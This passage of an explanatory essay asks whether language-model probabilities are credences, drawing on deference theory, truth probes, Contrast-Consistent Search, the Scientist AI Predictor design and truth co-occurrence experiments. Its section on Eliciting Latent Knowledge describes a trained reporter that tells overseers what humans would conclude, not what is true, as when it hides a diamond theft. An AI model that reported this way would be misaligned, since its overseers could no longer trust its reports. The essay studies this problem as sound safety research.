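Their more realistic speakers also try to be informative and brief, which lowers the probability of sentences that tell the listener nothing new, even if they are certainly true. Wagner and Abend's bananas are an example. Suppose that a writer who never errs mentions a banana's colour 2% of the time when it is yellow and 50% of the time when it is green, and that 95% of bananas are yellow. Yellow then accounts for only 43% of the colours mentioned (0.019 out of 0.019 + 0.025). A predictor that forecasts this writer's words perfectly will give the word "yellow" a probability of 0.43, though its credence that the banana is yellow ought to be 0.95.

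Text probabilities still contain information about meaning. Merrill and colleagues prove that, for uniformly truthful speakers, x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), where xy is the text in which y follows x. After saying x, such a speaker is just as likely to say y as to repeat x, because y is true whenever x is. If x could be true while y is false, y would be less likely. They prove a similar result, with a correction for the effort each sentence takes, for speakers who aim to be informative and brief. So an ideal predictor of truthful text has enough information to work out which sentences entail which, but that information comes from comparing several text probabilities, none of which is a credence. In this model, "truthful" means true to the speaker's own beliefs. The states w are what speakers believe, weighted by how often speakers with those beliefs contribute to the corpus, so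 even p(⟦z⟧) reflects what speakers believe and can be high when z is a common error.

The natural repair is to have someone ask the source whether p, so that the source has to answer, as the derivation above assumed. But the fact that a careful source is answering a question can itself be evidence about the answer. Suppose a predictor has a credence of 0.5 in a rumour, and fact-checkers take up false rumours four times as often as true ones. Among the rumours they take up, only one in five is true. Even if fact-checkers never make mistakes, the forecast that they will confirm this rumour, given that they take it up, is 0.2, while the credence is 0.5. The formula for c holds only if the presence of the source is unrelated to whether p is true.

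### Topics, shared errors and questions nobody can answer

The formula uses a single reliability, but sources know more about some subjects than others. Suppose an encyclopedia is right 99% of the time on geography, which makes up five-sixths of its entries, and 75% of the time on medicine, which makes up the rest. Overall it is right 95% of the time. If the predicted probability that it will assert some medical claim is 0.3, the overall figure gives a credence of 0.28, while the correct figure for medicine gives 0.1. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, use the term local deference for trusting a source on some questions but not others, as when someone relies on a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. A predictor would need a separate value of r for each kind of question. Since it could have these,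 differences between topics complicate the argument but don't defeat it.

Shared errors are more serious, because the argument gives an exact equality only as r approaches 1. Combining sources brings reliability closer to 1 if they make their mistakes independently. If three such sources are each right 95% of the time, the majority of them is right 99.3% of the time, and adding more sources raises the figure further. But if they all copied the same reference book, the majority is right only 95% of the time, however many sources there are. In the earlier example, a second careful source that says p raises the credence from 0.68 to 0.98 if the two are independent, but leaves it at 0.68 if the second copied the first. If a whole field has made the same mistake, the forecast for any source in that field will repeat it.

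Some questions have no competent source. For example, nobody knows whether the number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head was even when he died, and a sensible credence that it was even is about 0.5. A reliable source would answer that nobody knows, so the probability that it asserts "even" is close to 0. Excluding that answer and comparing only the probabilities of "even" and "odd" doesn't help, because a source that gave either answer would not be reliable.

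The defender can appeal instead to an imaginary source that always knows the answer, for which q equals c on every question. But this source can be described only as one that asserts p if and only if p is so, and no web address or writing style could convey that. To forecast what the source would say about Caesar's hair, the predictor would first have to work out the probability that the number of hairs was even. The credence can't consist in the forecast, because the forecast depends on it.

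The derivation with real sources already has the same difficulty. The reliability r is the probability that a source is right, and c is the probability that p is so. Neither is a probability of text, so someone who takes the first premise literally can't use either. A defender could try to estimate r from how often a source agrees with other texts, but a source can agree with them and still be wrong. The identity view can therefore use observable sources, which keeps it to probabilities of text but makes the equality approximate and sometimes badly wrong, or it can use an ideal source, which makes the equality exact but builds truth into the condition.

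### Deference to experts

Formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief, has a well-developed theory of when one's credence should match someone else's. The standard principle is called Reflection. In the version for a single claim, if π gives a person's own credences,

π(p | the expert's credence in p is x) = x.

Bas van Fraassen (1984) defended a principle of this form for a person's own future credences, and Haim Gaifman (1988) for experts. Dorst and colleagues count both among the many versions of Reflection. Averaging over the values that the expert's credence might take gives

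π(p) = Σ x · π(the expert's credence in p is x).

A person who defers to an expert thus has a credence equal to the expected value of the expert's credence. This is close to the conclusion that credence equals the probability of a reliable source's assertion, but an expert's credence in p can differ from the probability that the expert asserts p. Suppose the expert's credence in p is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.4. The person's credence should then be 0.225. If the expert answers with whichever of p and not-p seems more probable, the expert will certainly answer not-p, and the forecast q is 0.

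The argument is stronger if the source states a probability. A predictor that gives equal probability to the expert writing "5%" and "40%" can average the two numbers to get a credence of 0.225. This fits Wagner and Abend's preference for stated probabilities over token probabilities. But the credence is then an average of numbers that occur in texts, not the probability of any text, and calculating it requires treating "5%" as a degree of confidence in p.

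Reflection fails for experts who are unsure of their own expertise, whom Dorst and colleagues call modest. In one of their examples, exactly one of a and b is true, and the expert's credence in a is 0.7 if a is true and 0.4 if b is true. Someone who learns that the expert's credence in a is 0.7 can infer that a is true and should be certain of it, but Reflection requires a credence of 0.7. A popular repair, New Reflection, requires them to adopt the credences the expert would have after learning which credences are the expert's. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too permissive. If the expert has a credence of only 0.2 in whichever possibility is actual, someone who is undecided between the two still satisfies New Reflection, although the expert always favours the wrong answer.

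"Deference Done Better" proposes that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision using the expert's credences rather than one's own. A person can defer in this sense to a modest expert, one who is unsure of deserving deference, without satisfying Reflection. So trusting a source is not enough to justify a predictor in setting its credence equal to what it expects the source to say. The source must also be sure that it deserves deference, or the predictor must correct for the source's doubts about itself.

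Even where Reflection holds, it relates two sets of credences, the expert's and those of the person who defers. If someone hears a forecast of a 30% chance of rain and adopts a credence of 0.3, it would be odd to conclude that they have an opinion only about the forecaster and none about the weather. The identity view makes the corresponding claim about predictors, and the equation alone does not support it. A defender can reply that the person has other contact with rain, such as getting wet, whereas a base model has only received text. But then the identity no longer follows from the equality of two numbers. It rests on a claim about what a system trained only on text can represent.

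## Reliable sources and sources only believed to be reliable

The identity view relies on the condition that a reliable source is writing, and a base model has to work out from text alone which sources are reliable. Text contains signs of which sources people trust, such as whom they cite, whose corrections they accept and which websites editors allow as references. A source can have all these signs and still be wrong, and the people who trust it will then usually be wrong too. The main objection to the identity view is that a model conditioned on these signs predicts what trusted people would say, which is only a proxy for what is true.

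Text also contains some evidence against trusted sources. Suppose most sailors rely on a famous almanac whose tide times are wrong 5% of the time, while an obscure rival is wrong 1% of the time. If harbour logs record when the tides came in, a model that predicts the logs well will give more weight to the obscure almanac, whatever sailors think of it. The objection is therefore strongest for subjects with nothing like the harbour logs, such as much of history, psychology and politics, where every text about a claim comes from someone who already believes or doubts it.

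### Reporting what is so and simulating a human

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu drew the distinction behind this objection in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), the report that introduced the diamond-in-the-vault example. They asked how to train a system to answer questions about what a predictor has inferred. Training could produce a system that reports the truth, as far as the predictor's internal state reveals it, or one that answers with what a human would conclude from the visible evidence.

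If nobody has tampered with the vault, both systems answer that the diamond is there. If a thief has hidden the theft behind a screen, the first system answers that the diamond is gone and the second that it is still there. Trainers can reward the right answer only when they have another way to discover the theft. If no human could detect it, the trainers will label the wrong answer as correct and reward the second system.

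Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and the scientific director of the honest-AI nonprofit LawZero, applied this to language models in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He traced the problem to missing labels, since nobody can provide examples of what a model should believe where people don't know the answer. Training therefore reproduces the answers people give. Specifying that the writer is careful improves a base model's answers, because careful people make fewer mistakes, but each answer is still what a careful person would conclude.

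### A thousand checked claims

The difficulty is one of identification, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis equally well. Take two hypotheses about careful sources:

- T: they say what is true.
- E: they say what experts accept.

Suppose there are 1,000 claims that someone has checked, and that on all of them the experts accept the truth. Both hypotheses can allow for slips, so let a source depart from its rule 5% of the time. If the sources gave the true and accepted answer 950 times and the other answer 50 times, each hypothesis gives the results a probability of 0.95⁹⁵⁰ × 0.05⁵⁰. By Bayes' rule,

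posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence on T divided by its probability on E. Here it is exactly 1. Someone who began with even odds still has even odds, and someone who began at 9 to 1 in favour of E is still at 9 to 1. A million more claims of the same kind would change nothing.

A claim that experts get wrong does separate the hypotheses, by a factor of 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. Such claims in the history of science favour E. For much of the twentieth century, medical textbooks followed expert opinion in attributing stomach ulcers to stress and excess acid, until research in the 1980s showed that a bacterium causes most of them. Ten independent cases like this favour E over T by a factor of 19¹⁰, or about 6 trillion. A predictor that fits the historical record well should therefore treat even the best sources as following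 expert opinion.

This evidence creates a problem for the identity view. To count the ten cases as errors, a predictor needs an estimate of what causes ulcers that differs from its forecast for a 1970 textbook. A defender can say this estimate is a forecast for a later textbook. This reply works for errors people have since corrected, but textbooks have not yet corrected the errors that experts share today.

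When the likelihood ratio is 1, only the prior can favour one hypothesis over the other. One common kind of prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in its description. If T ("what is true") takes ten bits fewer to describe than E ("what experts accept"), the prior odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of T. Which description is shorter depends on what the predictor already represents. A detailed model of experts shortens the description of E, and a detailed model of the world shortens that of T.

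### Look-alike properties

Probes face the same problem, because Levinstein and Herrmann found some properties hard to separate from truth. A probe's labels must be beyond doubt, which excludes statements such as "Barry Bonds is the best baseball player of all time", "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase" and the claim that ambition led Caesar to invade Gaul. But a probe would be most useful on statements whose truth people don't already know. The left column below lists all the properties Levinstein and Herrmann identified, and the right column gives statements that would separate each one from truth.

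| What a probe might have found | Statements that would separate it from truth |
|---|---|
| True and contains no negation | True statements with "not" in them |
| True and in the style of Wikipedia | True statements in slang |
| True and easy to verify online | Truths that appear only in a paper archive |
| True and verifiable | Truths about events that left no trace |
| True and socially acceptable to assert | Rude or embarrassing truths |
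| True and commonly believed | Obscure or surprising facts |
| True or believed by most Westerners | Misconceptions common in the West |
| True or asserted in textbooks | Mistakes in textbooks |
| True or ambiguous | Ambiguous statements |
| Accepted by the scientific community | Mistakes that scientists still accept |
| Believed by a particular person | That person's mistakes |

Researchers can easily collect negated sentences, slang and obscure facts, but not mistakes that scientists still accept. Anyone who labeled such a mistake correctly would be disagreeing with the scientific community, so others would have little reason to trust the label. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that better data can eliminate some of these properties, but that eliminating all of them would mean giving up reliable labels.

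Researchers could partly avoid this problem by training a model only on text from before 1980 and using what doctors know now to label statements about ulcers. If a probe's scores matched the current view, that would be evidence against the interpretation that the probe tracks "accepted by the scientific community". If they matched the 1980 view, that would be only weak evidence for this interpretation, because the evidence available in 1980 may have supported that view.

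The first row of the table is close to what Levinstein and Herrmann observed. They trained probes on Meta's LLaMA 30B, using ordinary statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. The probes were 81–83% accurate, depending on the layer, on scientific facts left out of the training data. Accuracy fell to 37–41% on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", where guessing would have got about half right. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

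Wrong labels make it harder for a probe to isolate truth, because a probe learns to predict the labels. One dataset of scientific facts that Levinstein and Herrmann used includes the sentence that humans have five senses. Many people believe this, but humans have other senses, such as balance. If the sentence is labelled "true", the label matches common belief but not truth. Assuming that labels fail to match the property being learned 5% of the time, this one item favours common belief over truth by 19 to 1, while the thousand correctly labelled items favour neither.

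### Why coherence does not isolate truth

Labels might seem unnecessary if a probe could find truth by its logical behaviour. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be. Collin Burns and colleagues used this in 2022 in a method called Contrast-Consistent Search. It starts from pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, without any information about which is true. A probe p gives each of them a number between 0 and 1, and training lowers

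loss = (1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 every time, which would satisfy the first. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. The method can use statements that nobody can label, so it isn't restricted to easy facts.

Levinstein and Herrmann prove that properties other than truth satisfy the first condition too. For any claim A, the probability axioms require

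Pr(A) + Pr(not-A) = 1.

Let P be any property of statements, such as being commonly believed, and let A be the claim that x is true and has P. By one of de Morgan's laws, "not both" is the same as "not the one or not the other", so

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not-x or not-P(x)) = 1.

The same reasoning with "or" in place of "and" gives

Pr(x or P(x)) + Pr(not-x and not-P(x)) = 1.

Suppose that x is true with probability 0.9, and both true and commonly believed with probability 0.6. A probe that outputs 0.6 for x and 0.4 for its negation is consistent, but neither output is a credence in x or its negation.

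The proof is limited because the probe in this example reads a different property from each half of the pair, "true and commonly believed" from the statement and "false or not commonly believed" from the negation. If it read "true and commonly believed" from both, its two outputs would often add up to less than 1. For a claim that hardly anyone has considered, both could be close to 0, which the first term of the loss would penalise. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that testing against all the probability axioms would eliminate some properties, but think it would not come close to isolating truth.

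If a person's credences satisfy the probability axioms, a probe that reads off those credences will pass every test of coherence, however many false things the person believes. The axioms require only that credences be consistent with one another. A model simulating a careful and consistent human would therefore pass as easily as one that reports the facts.

The method also failed in a simpler way when Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA 30B. Their probes reached a very low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate, and 50% is the lowest possible score for this method. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one, so the probe had learned to detect negation, even though they had applied the adjustment that Burns and colleagues use to hide the difference. Burns and colleagues had reported accuracy above 80% on many datasets,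 but an average of only 62.1% for the one model in their study that, like LLaMA, processes text strictly from left to right. A better adjustment might fix this failure, but the proof would still apply.

### The Scientist AI Predictor

If data from ordinary text can't separate truth from what trusted people accept, developers could change the data, as Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their design, called Scientist AI, is built around a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. The Predictor is meant to treat questions about the world separately from questions about what people would say.

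The Predictor works with statement-variables. Each has the value 1 or 0 and is named by a sentence that is either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". "Hello!" doesn't qualify because it claims nothing, and neither does "Red is the best color", because it expresses a preference. Adding context turns them into statements that are true or false, such as that a certain person said "Hello!" or that this person prefers red.

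Before training, a program converts all the source texts into records of two kinds. A communication act records that someone claimed x, along with who, where and when. The record is true if the person made the claim, even if x is false. When a Flat Earth Society page states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the Predictor receives the fact that the page stated this. The other kind of record, written in factual syntax, presents x itself as true. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for direct measurements, the output of programs that someone has run, and proven statements. When in doubt, the program records a communication act, as it does for scientific theories in published papers.

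Factual syntax can also express a claim that nobody has verified, as a latent variable whose value the Predictor has to infer. Whenever a record says that someone claimed x, the system must include x itself among the possible explanations of the record. A part called the Explainer proposes others, such as what the speaker wanted or which group they belonged to, and the Predictor assigns each explanation a probability. So whenever the system explains why somebody called the Earth flat, the Predictor has to estimate the probability that the Earth is flat. That probability should be low, because a round Earth and a group of people with false beliefs explain the rest of the data better.

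The target of training is a Bayesian posterior. Let P₀ be a broad prior over causal models of the world, for example one that favours models with short descriptions, and let Dₙ be the dataset of n records. The ideal answer to the question how probable y is, given x, is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

The Predictor's answer is Q(y | x), and training minimises a loss that is zero only if Q equals Pₙ for every question. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest to the extent that it approximates Pₙ without shaping its answers to bring about some outcome. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, because Pₙ depends on the prior and on what the data contain.

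In this design, the identity view is false by construction, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest. The credence in x belongs to one variable and the forecast that a reliable source will assert x belongs to another, so the two numbers can differ. Bengio and colleagues also describe how to recover text probabilities, by defining for any unfinished text a statement that is true if the text continues with a particular token. They have not tested whether a trained system would keep this ability.

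The design depends on factual syntax keeping its meaning where nobody has verified anything. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system needs verified records, but that their subject hardly matters. A theorem doesn't help with understanding human psychology, but it is meant to teach the system how to express a property of the world rather than something a person said. People can later use the same syntax to ask about psychology or politics, where almost every record is a communication act.

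Bengio and colleagues say this works only if two assumptions hold. The first is that, with enough data, the causal models that best explain what people say will give a central place to facts about the world, because people's claims usually depend on such facts and one fact can explain many claims. The second is that a trained Predictor will not confidently misread the statements people ask it about. They argue informally for both, and describe them as premises that experiments would have to confirm.

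### Whether factual syntax is one more trusted source

Records in factual syntax also have sources: instruments, programs and proof checkers produce them, and people decide which results to admit. A sceptic can say that the designers have only added another source with a very good reputation, and that a question in factual syntax is about what this source would say. "x is so" and "the verifiers would record x" agree on every verified record, so the likelihood ratio between them is again 1.

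Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact in factual syntax. The statement is true, but astronomers concluded it from many measurements, so including it relies on their judgment. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host Rob Wiblin sketched a rough first version whose verified facts would be things that 99.9% of people agree with, and Bengio replied that this was the plan. A system that learned factual syntax from such a list could not distinguish "true" from "almost universally believed".

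At least in fields where people measure things, the design can use real measurements to test whether factual syntax marks what experts accept, which a list of textbook facts cannot do. Suppose that experts accepted 1,000 claims and measurements later contradicted 20 of them. If the factual records follow the measurements, those 20 cases count against the hypothesis that factual syntax marks what experts accept by 19²⁰ to 1, or more than 10²⁵ to 1. The design can also teach the Predictor how often experts are wrong.

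The measurements do not distinguish "x is so" from "measurement, computation or proof would confirm x". This hardly matters for the boiling point of a liquid, but it does for claims that none of these methods can settle, such as why Caesar invaded Gaul. Bengio and colleagues count people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable and expect the Predictor only to infer how probable they are. They formally require that the dataset, as it grows, come to reveal as much about the correct causal model as all the observable variables could. If two models agree on everything observable and differ only about Caesar's intentions, no amount of data will favour one over the other, so the choice between them depends on the prior.

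The paper's main answer is "semantic anchoring". The variable named "Caesar invaded Gaul out of ambition" gets its meaning from more than verified records. The same words also occur in claims by many authors, in translations and paraphrases, and in sentences that entail or contradict that statement. A system that uses one representation for the words in all these places can describe the data more briefly than one that gives them a special meaning in factual syntax. The special meaning would lengthen the description, so it would have to predict the data better to make up for this.

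This argument concerns the prior, which is where the identification problem arises. It works well against strange meanings of x, and also against the meaning "experts accept x". If x meant that experts accept x, the sentence "Experts accept x, but x is false" would contradict itself, and the Predictor would have to assign it a probability of 0. But people write such sentences about ulcers and other past mistakes, and these sentences make sense only if their two halves mean different things. In the example with the measurements, the Predictor should assign the sentence a probability of about 2% when x is an average claim that experts accept.

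A simulator of a careful human is harder to exclude. Careful people know that experts are sometimes wrong, so they would also give the sentence about 2%. They also respect paraphrase and entailment, and accept measurements. The description-length argument still somewhat favours truth, because a simulator has to represent both the world and a person reasoning about it. But a Predictor that explains communication acts has to represent careful people anyway. Using their conclusion as the answer may take only a few extra bits, and nobody has shown that this penalty would be large enough to exclude the simulator.

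In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge), Bengio (2025) was asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, and he said the meaning of the latent variables might drift. He had arguments that it shouldn't, but he couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the variables' meanings match an ordinary language model's interpretation of them. Such tests could detect a large drift, but they would be less useful for detecting a simulator of human judgment, because ordinary language models also learn the meanings of words from human text.

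Bengio and colleagues' second answer is that where anchoring is weak, the Predictor should express uncertainty or the surrounding system should withhold the response. When Wiblin asked whether factual syntax might fail to carry over to fields such as psychology, Bengio said the failure would show up as low confidence, with probabilities far from 0 and 1.

The identification problem itself gives some support to this answer. Suppose a question has two readings that fit the data equally well. On one, which concerns the facts, the answer should be 0.3. On the other, which concerns what careful people would conclude, it should be 0.99. A Bayesian who started with equal weights on the two readings still has equal weights after all the data, and answers

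0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.645,

which is too uncertain to act on. But if the system has settled on the second reading and gives it a weight of 0.99, the answer is

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.983,

and it will not abstain. A neural network that has learned one reading may have no remaining doubt about which reading is right. The assumption that the Predictor does not confidently misread statements is supposed to exclude this case, so abstention can't serve as a safeguard in case that assumption fails.

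### What the authors prove and what they assume

The formal results about accuracy compare Q with Pₙ. One of them concerns epistemic caution, which means not being confident where the posterior is not. At a level of 0.1, the Predictor fails on a question if Q is above 0.95 while Pₙ is below 0.9, or if Q is below 0.05 while Pₙ is above 0.1. Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of such questions goes to zero as training continues. The proof is correct, but the result follows almost directly from their assumption that differences of any fixed size between Q and Pₙ become rare with enough training, since every failure involves a difference of more than 0.05.

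Another result covers statements whose truth follows from the observed data. With enough data and computation, the Predictor's verdicts of "true", "false" and "unknown" on these statements approach those of the ideal posterior. Bengio and colleagues point out that most statements are not of this kind. For the rest, they suggest asking about the posterior itself, for example whether Pₙ puts the probability of some harm between 0.9 and 0.95. The prior and the data determine the answer, but it describes only Pₙ and would be the same if Pₙ were mistaken about the harm.

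Their main theorem is that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor if such Predictors are rare to begin with and training does not favour them too strongly. They argue that a drift in meaning is dangerous only when many errors combine to cause the same harm. The theorem could therefore hold for a Predictor that reports what careful people would conclude, so it is not evidence that factual syntax is about the facts.

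| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The Predictor comes close to the posterior on almost all questions people ask it | Assumed |
| Confident answers that the posterior does not share become rare | Proved from that assumption |
| The data reveal as much about the correct causal model as observable variables could | Required of the dataset |
| Facts about the world play a central role in the best explanations of what people say | Assumed, with informal arguments |
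| Factual syntax keeps its intended meaning on claims nobody has verified | Assumed, with informal arguments |

The Predictor's answers may still leave out some of what it has inferred. In the worst case Bengio described in his talk, it would confirm only what humans would say can be deduced and answer "unknown" to everything else. He thinks this is enough for safety, because people can refuse to act on an uncertain answer, but he accepts that it does not solve the problem Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed. Bengio and colleagues also accept that the network could contain beliefs that no sentence expresses, which their definition of epistemic caution permits.

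They report no experiments, and no published test of factual syntax seems to have followed by early October 2026. They do propose that researchers compare the Predictor's answers about x with its answers about whether someone would claim x. Researchers could also check whether its probabilities stay stable under paraphrase and translation and are consistent with entailment and contradiction, and try factual syntax on kinds of statement that appeared in training mostly as things people said. The first test would be the most informative because it would expose a system that does not distinguish x from claims of x, while a simulator of a careful and consistent human could pass the others.

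Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero plans to train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and training data. It also plans to fine-tune larger existing models, which would be cheaper but would lose the mathematical guarantees. In both cases it will mainly measure honesty, including with deception benchmarks. To the extent that these benchmarks use answers people can check, a Predictor that simulated careful human judgment would score well on them too.

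## Why predicting text can reward keeping track of truth

Ordinary language models learn from text alone, without the verified records that Bengio and colleagues propose. Some critics conclude from this that nothing inside the models could be about truth.

### The text-only view and the investor

Emily Bender and colleagues gave the best-known statement of the text-only view in 2021, when they called a language model a "stochastic parrot". On their account, a model stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using information about how words combine but "without any reference to meaning". Murray Shanahan reached a similar conclusion in 2022. He accepts that a model can store knowledge, but only as an encyclopedia does. Someone who says Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi was south of Rwanda is speaking figuratively. Because a basic model only predicts which words are likely to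 come next, Shanahan infers that its internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to whether those words are true.

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses an aim with the means to it. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about how firms will perform. Decision theory describes her choices with a utility function for what she wants and a probability function for what she believes. She values accurate beliefs only because they help her make money. Similarly, a system trained only to predict words could come to distinguish truth from falsehood because doing so improves its predictions.

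This shows only that tracking truth could help. Levinstein and Herrmann concede that in some settings nothing rewards accurate belief. They cite work on evolution in which organisms gain an advantage by misperceiving the payoffs of an interaction, and other work on when it is better not to learn from the environment. For example, an animal whose best action is the same in every season gains nothing by finding out which season it is. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. They also allow that a sceptic could accept that a model uses internal variables to predict text but deny that those variables can be true or false.

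The investor's beliefs are about particular firms, and she could do well without classifying statements as true or false. Likewise, a model needs information about Australia to predict "Canberra", but it doesn't need a general signal for truth. Researchers use truth probes to look for such a signal, one that applies to statements about rivers, chemical elements and film directors. Training rewards a model for having this signal only if the truth of one statement helps predict the words of another. If errors were scattered at random, knowing that a statement about France was false would not help predict the next sentence.

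### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to call the Earth flat later in the same text.

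To find out whether this is enough to produce a truth direction, they built an artificial world in which every text has the form

x y x′ y′.

Here x and x′ are subjects, such as "The capital city of France", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris". Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). A single hidden bit T determines how both attributes in the text are chosen. With probability ρ, T is 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise T is 0, and both are random draws from the set A of all attributes.

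A model that has memorised the facts but ignores T should predict the second attribute with

P(y′ = g(x′)) = ρ + (1 − ρ) / |A|,

where |A| is the number of attributes, and give each wrong attribute a probability of (1 − ρ) / |A|. A model that has inferred T can do better. In a true text it predicts y′ with certainty and has no loss, and in a false one it spreads its probability evenly and has a loss of log |A|. Its average loss is therefore (1 − ρ) log |A|. As the number of attributes grows, the difference between the two models' losses approaches the binary entropy of ρ,

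H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

With base-2 logarithms, this is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

Most of the reduction in loss at 0.99 comes from the rare false texts. Suppose there are 512 attributes. In a false text, the model that ignores T assigns a probability of about 0.01/512 to the attribute that actually follows, for a loss of 15.6 bits. The model that has inferred T assigns it 1/512, for a loss of 9 bits. This difference of 6.6 bits occurs in one text out of a hundred, so it reduces the average loss by 0.066 bits. The remaining 0.014 bits come from slightly greater confidence in the other 99 texts.

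T never appears in the text, but the first attribute almost always reveals it. If y is not the correct attribute of x, T must be 0. If y is correct, the chance that a random draw produced the match is only about 2 in 100,000. The full saving is possible only because the two attributes in this world are always either both correct or both random. A weaker connection between them would reduce the saving, and without any connection there would be no saving.

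### How one layer detects a mismatch

Ravfogel and colleagues first studied a transformer with a single layer, in which they fixed the word vectors and had the model attend equally to all the earlier words. For a subject x, the layer learned to add the vector of the remembered attribute, g(x), and subtract the vector of x. For an attribute y, it learned the reverse: it added the vector of the subject that y belongs to, g⁻¹(y), and subtracted the vector of y. Leaving out the weights, a pair contributes

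g⁻¹(y) − x + g(x) − y.

If the text pairs the capital of France with Paris, g(x) is y and g⁻¹(y) is x, so the vectors cancel. If it pairs the capital of France with Rome, four vectors remain: "capital of Italy" and "Paris" with a plus sign, and "capital of France" and "Rome" with a minus sign. The layer in effect compares the attribute it has stored with the one in the text, and a mismatch leaves a longer vector.

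A linear probe can't detect this difference directly, because the leftover vectors point in different directions for different pairs. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in their model no linear boundary separates true pairs from false ones at this stage. Normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed length, makes them separable. Suppose every vector also has a constant part of length 1, at right angles to the rest. For a true pair nothing else is left, so rescaling to length 1 leaves the constant part unchanged. For a false pair, the four leftover vectors, each of length 1, have a combined length of 2, so the total length is √5, or about 2.24, and rescaling shrinks the constant part to about 0.45. A linear probe can then separate true pairs from false ones by the size of the constant part.

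The same rescaling changes the prediction. After a true pair, the signal for the second subject's memorized attribute stays strong, so the model concentrates its probability on that attribute. After a false pair, that signal shrinks and the leftover signal from the first subject's attribute interferes with it, so the model spreads its probability more widely.

When the researchers trained all the parameters, including the word vectors, they found a similar arrangement. A subject and its correct attribute had roughly opposite values along the main direction in which the vectors varied, so the two values averaged close to zero. Before normalisation, a linear classifier did no better than always guessing the more common class, but after normalisation it separated true texts from false ones.

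In the simplified model, the separation also appeared when every training text was true (ρ = 1). The binary entropy is then 0, so inferring T cannot reduce the prediction loss, and the separation must have been a by-product of how the model stored its facts. When Ravfogel and colleagues also trained the attention, the separation still appeared at ρ = 0.999 but not at ρ = 1, where the model had learned to attend to the current word and ignore the earlier pair. Finding a truth direction therefore does not prove that training rewarded it, although the fully trained models developed one only when some of the training text was false.

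### Memorisation before truth

The fully trained models learned in two phases. In the main experiment, with one layer, 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of 128 texts. It then gave the correct attribute a probability near 1 even in false texts, where the first attribute was already wrong. The truth direction appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the model began to lower its probability for the correct attribute in false texts. This order makes sense because a model cannot detect a mismatch with an attribute it has not yet memorised. A higher ρ delayed the second phase, as expected if false texts provide most of the reward for tracking truth.

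Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same phases. Ravfogel and colleagues took simple facts from a dataset called CounterFact, made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same kind, and paired sentences so that both were true or both were false. By the end of training, the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly. But each model saw only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment did not test whether a single direction would work for several kinds. The researchers had also built the co-occurrence into the data.

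Evidence from a model trained on ordinary text is less tidy. They examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from different points in its training. They gave it sets of statements that followed either true or false context:

| Training step | Correct completions | AUROC of a probe for whether the context was true |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
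| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The truth signal grew alongside memorisation for much of training, rather than emerging only after memorisation levelled off. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because a real model keeps encountering new facts. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The circuit in the small model therefore demonstrates one possible mechanism, and they present it as one of several.

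### False context in Llama-3-8B

If a model has learned that falsehoods occur together, reading false statements should make it less confident of the correct answer that follows. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama-3-8B model with 128 sets of statements about which languages people speak. Compared with two true statements, two false ones cut the probability the model gave the correct answer by a factor of 4.55, which would reduce 0.80 to 0.18.

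They then tested whether the truth direction contributes to this effect. A linear classifier could separate true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. At layer 11, they computed a truth direction with the same formula as Marks and Tegmark and added three times this vector to the model's internal vectors as it processed the text. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false context, partly reversing the drop that the false statements had caused. The direction therefore influences the model's predictions, which the classifier's accuracy alone could not have shown.

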